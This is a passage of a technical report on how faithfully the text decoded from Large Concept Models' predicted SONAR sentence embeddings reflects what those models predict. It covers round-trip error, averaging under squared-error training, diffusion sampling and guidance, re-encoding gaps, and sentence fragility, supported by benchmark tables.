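| Model | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Summary phrases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CNN and Daily Mail* | | | |
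| Gemma-7B | 35.5 | 0.951 | 0.801 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.2 | 0.959 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| LCM 7B | 30.9 | 0.474 | 0.726 |
| *XSum* | | | |
| Gemma-7B | 17.9 | 0.116 | 0.963 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3 | 0.939 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 0.898 | 0.915 |
| LCM 7B | 23.8 | 0.603 | 0.561 |

The last column gives the share of the summary's three-word sequences that also appear in the article. Gemma's texts on XSum have poor fluency and are very long and repetitive, at almost 20 times the length of the summary.

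Rewording by the decoder would lower ROUGE-L and the share of phrases kept, so the explanation is plausible. But the LCM used the same decoder to summarize XSum articles, and its ROUGE-L of 23.7 there was higher than that of all three token-based models, the best of which scored 21.2. If the decoder's rewording lowered the score by five points or more on expansion, it would probably have lowered the summary scores too. However, XSum's reference summaries are themselves heavily reworded, so paraphrasing may lower scores less there.

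Other causes could produce the same ROUGE-L gap. The token-based models repeated more of the summary they had received, and a real article probably shares some of that wording. These models may also have seen some of the articles in training, a possibility that Barrault and colleagues raise about Llama on a different benchmark. The LCM may also have written about different events from those in the article, which no decoder could correct.

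Paraphrase is less likely to explain low fluency scores, since "warned" is as grammatical as "cautioned". With this decoder, the LCM's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles scored 0.767 for fluency, while its expansions scored 0.474. Expansion requires the model to invent most of the content, so the predicted vectors that the decoder had to turn into sentences were probably worse. Length doesn't explain the drop. The LCM scored 0.779 when it condensed documents of about 5,000 words into summaries of roughly 700 words, and its CNN and Daily Mail expansions were typically shorter than 400 words.

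One control would be to encode and decode the real articles with SONAR, then score the results for ROUGE-L and fluency, to separate the two causes. Any drop in the scores would be due to the decoder, at least for well-formed vectors. Barrault and colleagues do not include this control in their results for summary expansion.

### How errors add up over a document

A small error rate per sentence becomes a large one per document. If each sentence has a probability $p$ of acquiring a claim-changing error, and the errors are independent, a chain of $n$ sentences escapes them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. With an invented rate of 5% and 20 sentences, that is

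$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So only about 36% of such chains would contain no false claims, and the average chain would contain one. If the rate were 1% per sentence, 82% of chains would contain none.

Errors probably cluster in documents full of figures and names, so independence is a strong assumption. Suppose half of all documents never have an error and the other half have one in 10% of their sentences. The average rate is still 5%, but about 56% of 20-sentence documents would now have no errors, which is more than under independence. Among the error-prone documents, such as financial reports, the share would be lower than under independence, at only 12%.

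An LCM predicts the next sentence from the vector rather than the decoded text, so these errors mislead the reader but don't affect later predictions. If the decoder turns "300" into "800", the document may contradict itself, with 800 families leaving in one sentence and 300 returning in the next. An attentive reader might spot the conflict but couldn't tell whether the decoder or the LCM had made the error.

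### Whether repeated round trips settle

Errors could compound if someone repeatedly encoded and decoded a sentence. The reconstruction scores in *SONAR* and in the work of Barrault, Shardlow, Zinkovich and their colleagues all come from a single pass, so they don't measure this effect.

If the decoder always returns the same text for the same vector, as it does with ordinary beam search, each sentence determines the next one. The decoder's output also has a maximum length, so the number of possible sentences is finite, though enormous. Repeated encoding and decoding must therefore eventually reach either a sentence that reproduces itself exactly or a loop of several sentences, though this could take many passes. A reasonable guess is that the first pass changes the most, since afterwards the sentence already has wording that the decoder tends to produce, such as "warned" and "early stages".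 Anyone could test this with Meta's public SONAR models.

A sentence that no longer changes when it is encoded and decoded again can still be wrong. Once "800 families" is in the text, the encoder will treat it like any other figure, and later passes may preserve it as reliably as they would have preserved 300. Sending a decoded sentence through SONAR again can therefore show whether the wording is stable, but not whether the first decoding was right.

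### Decoding one vector into several languages

SONAR's decoder can decode the same vector into 200 languages, so errors can be found without the original sentence by comparing the decoded versions. If the English version has 800 families and the French and Spanish versions have 300, at least one of them is wrong. Even someone who doesn't read the languages can easily compare figures and many names.

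Comparing the English decoding of an embedding with one in another language is a more useful check if SONAR decodes that language well. When SONAR decoded embeddings of English speech, it scored 69.7 BLEU in English, 44.3 in French and 29.8 in Russian, with an average of 17.7 across all 200 languages. BLEU scores aren't strictly comparable between languages, and a correct translation can differ from the reference in more ways than a transcript can. Still, the low average suggests that SONAR decodes many languages too poorly to be a reliable check on the English version, and that a disagreement would often come from a mistake in the other language.

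Grammar also causes disagreements. French usually has to mark a committee chair as male or female, so the French version may specify a gender that the vector leaves open. Chinese verbs don't mark tense, so the Chinese version may not show whether the English tense is right.

Agreement between languages is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the encoder has blurred the number of families, every translation is decoded from the same blurred vector. All 200 languages also share one decoder, so they may share its preference for a likely word over a rare one. Three matching versions are therefore far from independent, and multiplying their error rates would greatly overstate how reliable they are.

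Using a second English decoder would avoid the problems of translation. The one that Barrault and colleagues retrained on noisy embeddings reads the same vectors as the standard decoder, so the two outputs could be compared directly. But it was developed from an existing SONAR decoder and probably retains some of the same tendencies. Before relying on either comparison for an LCM's predictions, researchers could test it on real sentences and count how often a difference between versions coincides with an error, and how often all the versions contain the same false claim.

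## How the model predicts the next vector, and how far predictions fall from real sentences

In an ordinary round trip, the decoder receives the embedding of a real sentence. With an LCM, it receives a predicted vector, which can be any list of 1,024 numbers, including one that no sentence would produce. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which describes a later model that predicts groups of tokens as vectors, gives this risk as a reason to restrict what the network can output.

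The distance between an LCM's predictions and real sentences depends on how the model was trained. Barrault and colleagues mainly compared training by squared error with training by diffusion. They also tried building the vector from a fixed set of parts, which worked less well than diffusion.

### Squared error and the average sentence

The simplest model, the Base-LCM, is a 32-layer transformer of the usual kind. An input layer first rescales each entry of the SONAR vectors, subtracting its median and dividing by the spread of the middle half of its values, so that entries with a wide range don't dominate. An output layer reverses this. In training, the network receives the real sentences up to some point in a document and predicts an embedding $\hat{x}$ for the next one. The loss is the squared distance to the real next embedding $x$:

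$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2$$

A document usually has many reasonable next sentences, but the network has to output a single vector. Suppose that after "Two villages lost power", half the reports in the training data continue with a repair and the other half with an evacuation. In a simplified two-dimensional space, the repair sentence has the embedding (1, 0) and the evacuation sentence has (0, 1). If the network predicts the repair, its loss is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. If it predicts (0.5, 0.5), its loss is 0.5 every time. The midpoint therefore gives the lowest average loss, even though it isn't the embedding of either sentence.

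The same holds for any number of continuations. If $\mu$ is their average, weighted by probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{x} - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2$$

The network can't change the last term, so it does best by outputting $\mu$. More data or a larger network would only bring the prediction closer to the average.

An appendix to *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives examples of what SONAR's decoder produces from such an average. One example uses two restaurant reviews, the first calling the food terrible and the service slow, the second calling the food excellent and the service prompt. The midpoint between their embeddings decodes to "The food in this restaurant is excellent and the service is slow." In another example, the midpoint between a sentence about running in the park and one about walking in the library decodes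 to a sentence about walking in the park.

The appendix presents these results as evidence that SONAR's space is well behaved, since the meaning changes gradually along the line. But they are a problem for anyone reading an LCM's decoded output, because the mixed review is fluent and specific, and nothing in it suggests that the prediction lay between two opposite reviews. A token-based model in the same position would give "terrible" and "excellent" similar probabilities, and anyone with access to those probabilities could see the split.

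Unequal odds are even harder to detect. If the first review is three times as likely as the second, a model trained to minimize squared error should predict a vector a quarter of the way from the first to the second. At that point, the decoder still outputs the same words as at the first review, saying that the food is terrible and the service slow. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the text whether the model had learned odds of three to one or complete certainty.

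These pairs were easy to blend because both sentences in each pair have the same structure. The possible next sentences of a news report differ in topic, length and grammar, so the average of hundreds of them may not be close to any sentence.

### Diffusion, step by step

Diffusion is a method from image generation, where a prompt also has many correct answers. To train a diffusion LCM, the developers take the real next embedding $x^0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

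$$x^t = \alpha_t\, x^0 + \sigma_t\, \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$$

The diffusion models use 100 noise levels, from nearly clean to pure noise. The network receives the noisy vector, the noise level and the earlier sentences, and must output the clean embedding. The loss is still squared error, so the best output at each noise level is an average over the continuations that could have produced that noisy vector. The less noise there is, the fewer of these continuations remain.

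In the two-sentence example, pure noise contains no information about the answer, so the best output is again (0.5, 0.5). Suppose noise then makes up half of the variance and the noisy vector is (0.9, 0.1). This vector more likely came from the repair sentence, and the best estimate is about (0.76, 0.24). If the vector is still (0.9, 0.1) when noise makes up only a tenth of the variance, the best estimate is almost exactly (1, 0).

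To generate a sentence, the program works from noise towards a clean vector:

1. It draws a random vector, scaled to 0.6 of the standard noise level.
2. The network estimates the clean embedding from this vector, the noise level and the context.
3. The program uses the estimate to compute a slightly less noisy vector and returns to step 2.

The result after 40 rounds is the predicted vector. Barrault and colleagues found that more rounds made the text fit its context better, but with diminishing returns. Because the process starts from random noise, two runs on the same context can produce different sentences.

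The two diffusion models process the context differently. One-Tower is a single transformer with 32 blocks that takes in the clean vectors of the earlier sentences together with the noisy one, each labelled with its noise level. Two-Tower has a *contextualizer*, whose five layers process the earlier sentences, and a *denoiser*, whose 13 layers refine the noisy vector. The denoiser gets information about the earlier sentences only from the contextualizer's output, not from their vectors directly. The developers chose Two-Tower for the 7B model because it needs less memory.

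Neither squared-error training nor diffusion training uses the SONAR decoder, so the loss doesn't penalize a vector that is close to the right embedding but decodes badly.

### Guidance exaggerates the context

The sampling process has another ingredient that affects how to interpret the text. In about 15% of training cases the developers hide the context, so the network also learns which sentences are likely in general. When generating, they combine the two predictions by a method called *classifier-free guidance*. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a sentence without context and $p(x \mid c)$ its probability in context $c$, the combined probability is proportional to

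$$\frac{p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}}{p(x)^{\gamma-1}}$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary prediction. Barrault and colleagues used $\gamma = 3$ by default, and the example evaluation command in their code's instructions, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, also uses 3.

Suppose the repair and the evacuation are equally common in general, but this context makes the repair more likely, at 70% to 30%. The cubes of 0.7 and 0.3 are 0.343 and 0.027, so guidance raises the repair's probability from 70% to about 93%. Someone who ran the model 100 times to measure its uncertainty would see roughly 93 repairs and seven evacuations. The model's 40 approximate steps won't match the formula exactly, but the formula shows the direction of the error. Repeated runs can reveal that a diffusion LCM has several continuations available, which a single run can't, but at this setting they will tend to understate the model's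 uncertainty. Running the model at $\gamma = 1$ should give more accurate proportions, but somewhat worse text.

Guidance can also push the vector too far. If the network estimates (0.5, 0.5) without context and (0.7, 0.3) with it, a setting of 3 triples the change and gives (1.1, −0.1), which lies beyond both sentences. The developers limit this overshoot with a rescaling step from image generation. As they increased guidance, the text depended more on the context and repeated more of it, and the vectors moved further from the real next sentence.

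### Two distances to the real next sentence

Barrault and colleagues tested the small models' predictions by giving each model the true beginning of a document and comparing the next sentence it predicted with the one that actually followed. The models were all trained on the same data for the same number of steps. The test documents were 1,871 five-sentence stories, 1,000 web pages from C4, 1,000 Wikipedia articles and 61 Gutenberg books.

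They report two distances. The *vector distance* runs from the predicted vector to the embedding of the real next sentence:

$$d_{\text{vector}} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert$$

The *text distance* starts from the decoded text instead. They decode the prediction, encode the resulting sentence with SONAR and measure from there:

$$d_{\text{text}} = \lVert \text{encode}(\text{decode}(\hat{x})) - x \rVert$$

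Two further scores show whether the prediction is useful. *Contrastive accuracy* is the share of other sentences in the batch that lie further from the predicted vector than the real next sentence does. *Mutual information* measures how well the decoded sentence $\hat{s}$ fits the ten real sentences before it. It uses GPT-2, a small token-based model, to compare how probable the sentence is with and without them:

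$$\frac{1}{|\hat{s}|}\left[\log p(\hat{s} \mid \text{context}) - \log p(\hat{s})\right]$$

Here $|\hat{s}|$ is the number of tokens in $\hat{s}$. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would give coherent text a negative score. The order above fits how Barrault and colleagues interpret their results, because they treat higher scores as better.

| Documents | Model | Vector distance | Text distance | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information |
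|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Base-LCM | 0.177 | 0.237 | 72.4% | 0.062 |
| | One-Tower | 0.236 | 0.236 | 80.2% | 0.977 |
| | Two-Tower | 0.233 | 0.231 | 80.6% | 1.137 |
| C4 | Base-LCM | 0.204 | 0.261 | 69.1% | −0.105 |
| | One-Tower | 0.279 | 0.273 | 77.1% | 1.110 |
| | Two-Tower | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 1.134 |
| Wikipedia | Base-LCM | 0.229 | 0.283 | 69.6% | 0.071 |
| | One-Tower | 0.324 | 0.311 | 80.9% | 1.202 |
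| | Two-Tower | 0.307 | 0.297 | 78.8% | 1.307 |
| Gutenberg | Base-LCM | 0.207 | 0.264 | 67.8% | −0.184 |
| | One-Tower | 0.284 | 0.281 | 75.1% | 0.725 |
| | Two-Tower | 0.267 | 0.267 | 73.0% | 0.684 |

The Base-LCM's vectors are the closest to the true vectors on every collection, yet its sentences are the worst by a wide margin. On C4 and Gutenberg its mutual information is negative, which means GPT-2 assigns its sentences a slightly lower probability after the preceding text than on their own. If the logarithms are natural, Two-Tower's score of 1.134 on C4 means that the context makes each token about three times as probable. After fine-tuning on stories, the Base-LCM scored 23.7 on ROUGE-L, ten points below the diffusion models. On an automatic coherence measure that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.48, while both diffusion models scored more than 0.93.

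Averaging, which Barrault and colleagues propose as a hypothesis, explains this combination well, and the table allows a rough check that they don't make. If one model always predicts the average continuation and another picks a continuation at random with the correct probabilities, the second model's squared distance from the truth is on average exactly twice as large, so its typical distance should be larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. In the table, the diffusion models' vector distances are 1.29 to 1.41 times the Base-LCM's. The match is only approximate, since the table gives plain averages of distances and guidance reduces the variety of the diffusion models' predictions. But the gap is about the size one would expect if the Base-LCM outputs averages and the diffusion models output particular continuations.

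Distance from the real next sentence is therefore a misleading measure of a next-sentence model. A model that had learned the probabilities perfectly and sampled from them would score worse than one that always predicted a vector between the likely sentences. Cosine similarity has the same problem. In *Using Base-LCM to Monitor LLMs*, an outside group trained its own squared-error LCM and compared it with two small token-based models, scoring each by cosine similarity to the real continuation. The comparison probably favours the LCM, because it can place its vector between several continuations, while the token-based models have to write one.

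Mutual information also has a weakness, because a model can raise it by repeating the context. On C4, the cosine similarity between Two-Tower's prediction and the most similar earlier sentence was on average 2.3 times that of the real next sentence. Barrault and colleagues note that the diffusion models' higher mutual information goes along with a stronger tendency to paraphrase the context. Repetition can't fully explain the higher mutual information, since the Base-LCM's ratio was almost as high at 2.0 and its mutual information was below zero. Still, a decoded sentence that mostly restates an earlier one reveals little about where the model is taking an argument, even if the decoding is faithful.

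### How far is 0.26?

The distances are hard to interpret without a scale. Barrault and colleagues don't report how far apart two unrelated sentences, or two paraphrases of the same sentence, usually are in SONAR's space, but their results provide a rough scale.

The text distance is the distance between the embeddings of two pieces of text, the generated sentence and the real one. It averages between 0.23 and 0.31 for the models in the table, so two different continuations of the same document are typically this far apart, at least when one of them comes from an LCM.

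Two-Tower's contrastive accuracy on C4 was 75.4%, so about a quarter of the other sentences in the batch were closer to its prediction than the real next sentence was. Its error of 0.265 therefore can't be much smaller than the usual distance between a prediction and an unrelated sentence.

SONAR distances may also be unreliable at this range. Barrault and colleagues point out that SONAR's training guarantees nothing about sentences that are only loosely related. A distance of 0.25 doesn't necessarily mean a closer match in meaning than a distance of 0.30.

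The analysis above assumes that the reported scores are plain distances, although the training loss uses squared distances. The paper defines the scores without a square, and the code's instructions don't define them differently. The ratios above, 1.3 to 1.4, also fit plain distances better. If the scores were squared distances, a model that picks continuations at random should score about twice as high as one that averages. A diffusion model with little variety in its output could lower that ratio, so this is supporting evidence at best.

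### What the difference between the distances shows

For a reader, the more important question is how far the decoder moved the prediction when it turned it into text. That distance is the *re-encoding gap*:

$$g = \lVert \text{encode}(\text{decode}(\hat{x})) - \hat{x} \rVert$$

If the gap is close to zero, the decoded sentence's embedding nearly matches the one the LCM predicted. The real next sentence doesn't appear in this formula.

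Barrault and colleagues introduced the text distance to detect predictions unlike any real sentence. They expect the difference between the two distances to grow as predictions move further from the embeddings of real text, but they don't report that difference. If they are right, the Base-LCM's predictions stray from real sentences and the diffusion models' predictions hardly do. On C4, the Base-LCM's distance rises from 0.204 to 0.261 after decoding, while the distance for Two-Tower, a diffusion model, falls from 0.265 to 0.261. Two-Tower's distance doesn't change on Gutenberg.

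The difference between the two distances can't support that conclusion about the diffusion models, because the predicted vector and the re-encoded text can be equally far from the real next sentence and still be far from each other. If the real sentence is at (0, 0), the predicted vector at (0.26, 0) and the re-encoded text at (0, 0.26), both distances are 0.26 and the difference is zero. But the text is 0.37 from the vector it is supposed to express, further than either is from the real sentence.

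By the triangle inequality,

$$|d_{\text{text}} - d_{\text{vector}}| \;\le\; g \;\le\; d_{\text{text}} + d_{\text{vector}}$$

The same limits hold for averages over many sentences. On C4, the average distance that decoding moved the Base-LCM's predictions must be between 0.057 and 0.465, and for Two-Tower it must be between 0.004 and 0.526. These ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't show that decoding moved Two-Tower's predictions less. Averaging also hides movement, because a sentence that ends up 0.1 closer to the truth cancels one that ends up 0.1 further away.

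Even a large gap between a predicted vector and the re-encoding of its decoded text wouldn't prove that the vector was off-manifold, meaning away from the region where real sentences lie. Suppose an LCM predicts exactly the embedding of a sentence about 300 families and the decoder writes 800. The gap then comes entirely from the decoder's mistake. A small gap does show that the vector is near a point that real text can reach, because the re-encoded text is itself such a point and the nearest one can be no further away.

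### Noise and averaging pull in opposite directions

Barrault and colleagues' comparison of *noise schedules* contains a case that fits their reading badly. A noise schedule determines how much of its training a diffusion model spends at each noise level. They trained seven Two-Tower models with different schedules, with these results on C4:

| Schedule | Vector distance | Text distance | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information |
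|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, narrow (0.8, −1) | 0.252 | 0.255 | 70.6% | 0.936 |
| Sigmoid (1.5, −1) | 0.257 | 0.259 | 74.0% | 1.083 |
| Cosine, the default | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 1.134 |
| Quadratic-1 | 0.268 | 0.264 | 75.7% | 1.252 |
| Quadratic-2 | 0.270 | 0.265 | 76.2% | 1.252 |
| Sigmoid (1.5, −2) | 0.277 | 0.267 | 77.2% | 1.173 |
| Sigmoid, wide (3.5, 0) | 0.307 | 0.265 | 80.3% | 1.154 |

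The model with the wide schedule, which spreads its training evenly over a broad range of noise levels, predicts the vectors furthest from the truth, but its decoded text is as close to the truth as that of the other models. Decoding reduced the distance from 0.307 to 0.265, and on Wikipedia from 0.347 to 0.303. By the triangle inequality, decoding must have moved this model's vectors by at least 0.042 on average, while the guaranteed minimum for the default model is 0.004. A test that counted only a rise in distance as a sign of off-manifold vectors would miss this movement and rate the wide-schedule model's vectors as the most sentence-like.

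A likely explanation is that vectors can leave the region of real sentences in two ways. An average of several sentence embeddings is fairly close to all of them, but the decoder has to produce one particular sentence. That sentence's embedding is usually further than the average from the true next sentence's embedding, as with the Base-LCM. A vector with leftover noise is roughly a sentence embedding plus a component unrelated to any sentence. The decoder discards that component, which brings the result closer to the true embedding.

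If the discarded component is perpendicular to the differences between sentences, which is a natural assumption for random noise in 1,024 dimensions, Pythagoras' theorem gives its length. For the wide schedule on C4 it is

$$\sqrt{0.307^2 - 0.265^2} \approx 0.155$$

For the default Two-Tower, the same calculation gives 0.046, more than ten times the 0.004 difference between its two distances. For the Base-LCM, where the decoder moves the vector outwards, it gives 0.163. These figures are estimated from averages under a convenient assumption, but they suggest that the Base-LCM and the wide-schedule model have similar re-encoding gaps, even though their differences have opposite signs. A model with some averaging and some leftover noise could have a considerable gap even if its two distances were equal, and the default Two-Tower may be such a model.

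Another odd pattern in the table is that, from top to bottom, the vectors get further from the truth while contrastive accuracy rises at every step. The results on Wikipedia follow the same order. Barrault and colleagues say that the narrow schedule makes the model behave more like the Base-LCM, while the wide one teaches it to tell the right sentence from others. The text distance barely changes, staying between 0.255 and 0.267 on C4, while the vector distance ranges from 0.252 to 0.307. Decoding removes much of the difference between these models' vectors, so a reader who saw only their sentences would have difficulty telling which model had produced the noisier vectors.

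The developers saw something similar when they changed how much each noise level counts in the loss. One weighting raised the vector distance on C4 from 0.265 to 0.280, but it raised the text distance only from 0.261 to 0.264.

Measuring the re-encoding gap directly would settle much of this, and it would take only one more subtraction, because anyone who computes the text distance already has the predicted vector and the re-encoded text. The measurement would need a baseline, because the embeddings of real sentences also shift when SONAR decodes and re-encodes them. If the average gap were 0.05 for real sentences and 0.06 for an LCM's predictions, decoding would add little error of its own. If the average for predictions were 0.16 instead, a reader would have good reason to distrust the text. A group that trained both the Base-LCM and Two-Tower could also test the averaging hypothesis by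 checking whether the Base-LCM's vectors lie closer to the centre of the space than real embeddings do.

### Predictions that build on predictions

In all these tests, the models received real sentences as context. When an LCM writes a document, the context also includes its own earlier predictions. Its basic training used only embeddings of real sentences as context, so from the second generated sentence onwards, its inputs may be unlike those it was trained on.

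The distances in the tables therefore describe the first sentence that an LCM adds to a human text. They could be larger by the tenth, since an off-manifold vector in the context might worsen the next prediction, which then becomes part of the context. Generation also stops when two consecutive predictions have a cosine similarity above 0.9, which would catch repetition, a known symptom of trouble in generated text. To find out whether the vectors drift before that point, one could plot the re-encoding gap against sentence position in the generated document.

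## How the decoder treats vectors that no sentence produced

SONAR's decoder has no way to reject a vector. At each step it computes a score $s_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The decoder's token probabilities add up to 1 for any vector, so there is always a most likely token, and no token means "this is not the embedding of a sentence". The decoder would produce some output even from a list of 1,024 random numbers.

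The decoder will often output fluent text even from a vector that no sentence produced, because it relies on the words it has already generated as well as on the vector. For example, it can add "Scotia" after "Halifax, Nova" based on those words. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that an LCM predicted anything like a real sentence's embedding.

The decoder's token probabilities might be more useful. If an odd vector makes the decoder spread its probability over many tokens, a program could flag the sentence as doubtful. Someone would first have to test this on vectors known to be odd, since neural networks can also assign high probability to an answer when the input is unlike anything in their training.

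### Many vectors, one sentence

Each sentence has a *region*, the set of all vectors that the decoder turns into that sentence. A reader who sees the decoded sentence "Power returned in the evening" learns that the predicted vector lies in that sentence's region, but not where in the region it lies or how far it is from the sentence's own embedding.

The region of vectors that decode to a given text must be huge on average. An embedding of 1,024 16-bit numbers has 16,384 bits, while a text of 200 one-byte characters has 1,600. If the decoder wrote only texts up to that length, there would be more than $2^{14{,}000}$ vectors for each possible text. But most of these vectors are nothing like an LCM's predictions, so we can't tell from this count how far a region extends around its sentence's embedding.

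SONAR's training gives some reason to expect that wide regions of the embedding space decode to the same sentence. As *SONAR* notes, a deep decoder can more easily turn different points into the same sentence, and the interpolation training rewarded SONAR's decoder for doing so. This makes the decoder more tolerant of slightly misplaced vectors, but it also makes the text weaker evidence of where the vector was.

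### Fragility

Barrault and colleagues found that a small change to some embeddings destroys the meaning of the decoded text. They call such embeddings *fragile*. To measure fragility, they take a text fragment $w$ with embedding $x$ and proceed as follows:

1. They rescale $x$ in the same way as the LCM's input layer.
2. They mix the result with random noise $\epsilon$ of variance $\alpha$, where 0 is no noise and 1 is pure noise.
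3. They reverse the rescaling and decode the noisy vector.
4. They score the decoded text against $w$.

In symbols, the noisy vector is

$$x_{\alpha} = \text{denormalize}\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\text{normalize}(x) + \sqrt{\alpha}\;\epsilon\right)$$

and fragility is the average score with a minus sign, so that a higher value means a more fragile sentence:

$$\text{fragility}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\epsilon}\left[\text{score}(w, \text{decode}(x_{\alpha}))\right]$$

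They did this for 50 million random fragments at nine noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9, or 450 million noisy vectors in total. They compared the decoded text with the original using BLEU and cosine similarity under mGTE, an encoder unrelated to SONAR. An outside encoder is a sensible choice because SONAR's own encoder might confuse the same sentences that its decoder does.

As the noise increased, BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity, so the wording changed sooner than the general meaning. But cosine similarity, like other meaning-based scores, can be high even if 300 families have become 800.

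The fragility averages also include much heavier noise than an LCM's predictions probably contain. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk, 2026) reports a total variance of 0.049 for the SONAR embeddings of a collection of video captions, so two random captions are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 0.049} \approx 0.31$ apart. If the embeddings' entries roughly follow bell curves, a noise level of 0.1 moves a caption's vector by about 0.10. A level of 0.9 moves it by about 0.32, which is about as far as replacing it with an unrelated caption would.

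A rough estimate from Two-Tower's two distances puts the leftover noise in its predictions at length 0.046 with the default schedule and 0.155 with the wide one. So the lightest noise in the fragility study is about twice as strong as the noise left with the default schedule. Web text is more varied than captions, so the true figures may differ. Still, the fragility study is better suited to ranking sentences by fragility than to predicting how often an LCM's text goes wrong.

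### Which sentences break first

As texts get longer, both fragility scores get worse much faster than the results of an ordinary round trip. This is probably because a longer sentence has more details to fit into the same 1,024 numbers, so less noise is needed to blur each one. But Barrault and colleagues observed that short, complex technical phrases can be more fragile than everyday phrases of similar length.

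The most fragile 5% of fragments were typically links, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries and text that mixes languages. Barrault and colleagues suggest that SONAR wasn't trained on such material, or that its tokenizer splits it badly. They propose using fragility to filter such fragments out of the training data.

Readers are also least likely to notice errors in these sentences. If a word in the middle of a news sentence is lost, the decoder can often restore it from the words around it, but the surrounding text gives little help with the digits of a reference number. The decoder will still write digits, and a reader can't tell from looking at them whether they are right.

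Barrault and colleagues also tried giving fragile sentences less weight when training a Two-Tower model. Scoring every training sentence by decoding it repeatedly would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small network to estimate fragility. On C4, contrastive accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.5%, but text distance rose from 0.261 to 0.273 and mutual information fell slightly. They didn't adopt the method. A model trained this way would have learned least from sentences full of figures and references, which are already the hardest to decode reliably.

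### A decoder trained on noisy vectors

For the same study, the developers fine-tuned a SONAR decoder for English on a sample of the LCM's training data. They added noise to the embeddings, using the fragility formula, so that the decoder would better handle the LCM's imperfect predictions. In tests without noise, fine-tuning raised auto-encoding BLEU from 79.5 to 88.0 on FLORES and from 75.7 to 87.5 on C4. In tests with noise, both fragility scores fell much more slowly than with the standard decoder.

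The gains on clean text don't prove that training with noise helped, because the new decoder also received extra training on English and on text similar to some of the test collections. Barrault and colleagues don't report a version with the same extra training but no noise. The new decoder's slower decline under noise is more direct evidence, although the test noise was the same kind as the training noise.

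There is a strong case for using this noise-trained decoder with an LCM if the LCM's errors are mostly leftover noise. Suppose the LCM outputs the embedding of a sentence about 300 families plus a small random error. The standard decoder might garble the sentence, while the noise-trained decoder has a better chance of recovering it. The garbled version would misrepresent the LCM's prediction, because the noise carried no information.

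However, a decoder that tolerates more noise also tends to favour common sentences. For a vector $v$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry, the most probable original is the sentence $w$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(w) - \frac{\lVert v - e(w)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $p(w)$ is how common the sentence is and $e(w)$ is its embedding. Imagine two sentences whose embeddings are one unit apart, the first 20 times as common as the second. A vector on the line between them lies 0.8 from the common sentence and 0.2 from the rare one. The common sentence gains $\ln 20 \approx 3$ from the first term, and the rare one gains $0.3/\sigma^2$ from the second. With a variance of 0.05 the rare sentence wins by 6 to 3, but with a variance of 0.2 it loses by 1.5 to 3.

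A real decoder only approximates this rule, but training on noisier vectors should push it in the same direction. That usually helps users who want readable output, but it makes unexpected reasoning harder to find, because the decoder may replace an unusual prediction with a familiar sentence whose embedding is nearby.

Noise training also has no obvious benefit for averages. A vector halfway between a repair and an evacuation isn't a noisy version of either, so the text will be misleading whichever one the decoder writes. The standard decoder might at least produce an awkward sentence that alerts the reader. With a noise-tolerant decoder, the re-encoding gap could still reveal the problem, so anyone who reads an LCM through one has even more reason to report that gap next to each sentence.

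### The same vector under two decoders

Fragility depends on the decoder as well as the embedding, since the two decoders got different scores on the same noisy vectors. *SONAR* also compares transcripts that its decoder produced from the same speech embeddings before and after the interpolation training. Their BLEU rose from 64.7 to 69.7 for English, from 54.3 to 64.1 for French and from 17.7 to 25.7 for Swahili, so the two versions of the decoder must have written different texts for at least some of the embeddings.

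Many of these differences may be in wording only. For English, BERTScore rose by just 0.003, and when the two decoders translated the French recordings into English, their BLEU scores were 33.3 and 33.4. Even so, the text decoded from a vector depends on the decoder, so a readout should include the decoder's name.

### Predictions with a known target

Decoded text from an LCM is hard to judge because nobody knows which sentence the predicted embedding should represent. Other researchers have predicted sentence embeddings from inputs for which the intended text is known. SONAR's developers used speech, Shardlow used difficult sentences to be simplified, and Qiu and colleagues used video. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) used brain recordings, though with a different embedding space.

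| Input | Metric | Text decoded from a real embedding | Text decoded from a predicted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speech | BLEU | about 80 | 69.7 |
| Difficult sentences | BLEURT | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Video clips | BLEU | at least 81 | 39.0 |
| Brain recordings | BERTScore | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The drops aren't comparable between rows. A recording has one correct transcript, but a video has many good captions and a sentence has many good simplifications, so some of the captions and simplifications that lost points were probably acceptable. The two figures in each row also don't always come from the same test sentences.

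### Speech

SONAR's developers built their speech encoders from w2v-BERT, a speech model with 600 million parameters. They tested the encoders on FLEURS, a set of recordings of FLORES sentences. For English, decoding the speech embeddings scored only about ten BLEU points lower than decoding the embeddings of written sentences.

A search test shows errors in the vectors more clearly because it doesn't use a decoder. The developers repeated xsim++, the search among altered sentences, with speech embeddings. The error rate was 12.3% for spoken French and 4.8% for written French. For Russian, where the encoder had only about 200 hours of training recordings, the rates were 24.6% and 6.5%. The spoken and written test sets aren't identical, but the difference in error rates is large.

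For almost a quarter of the Russian recordings, some other English sentence was closer to the recording's vector than the correct translation was. The decoder must still output a sentence for each of these vectors, and that sentence can get details wrong even when the topic is right.

### Simplified sentences

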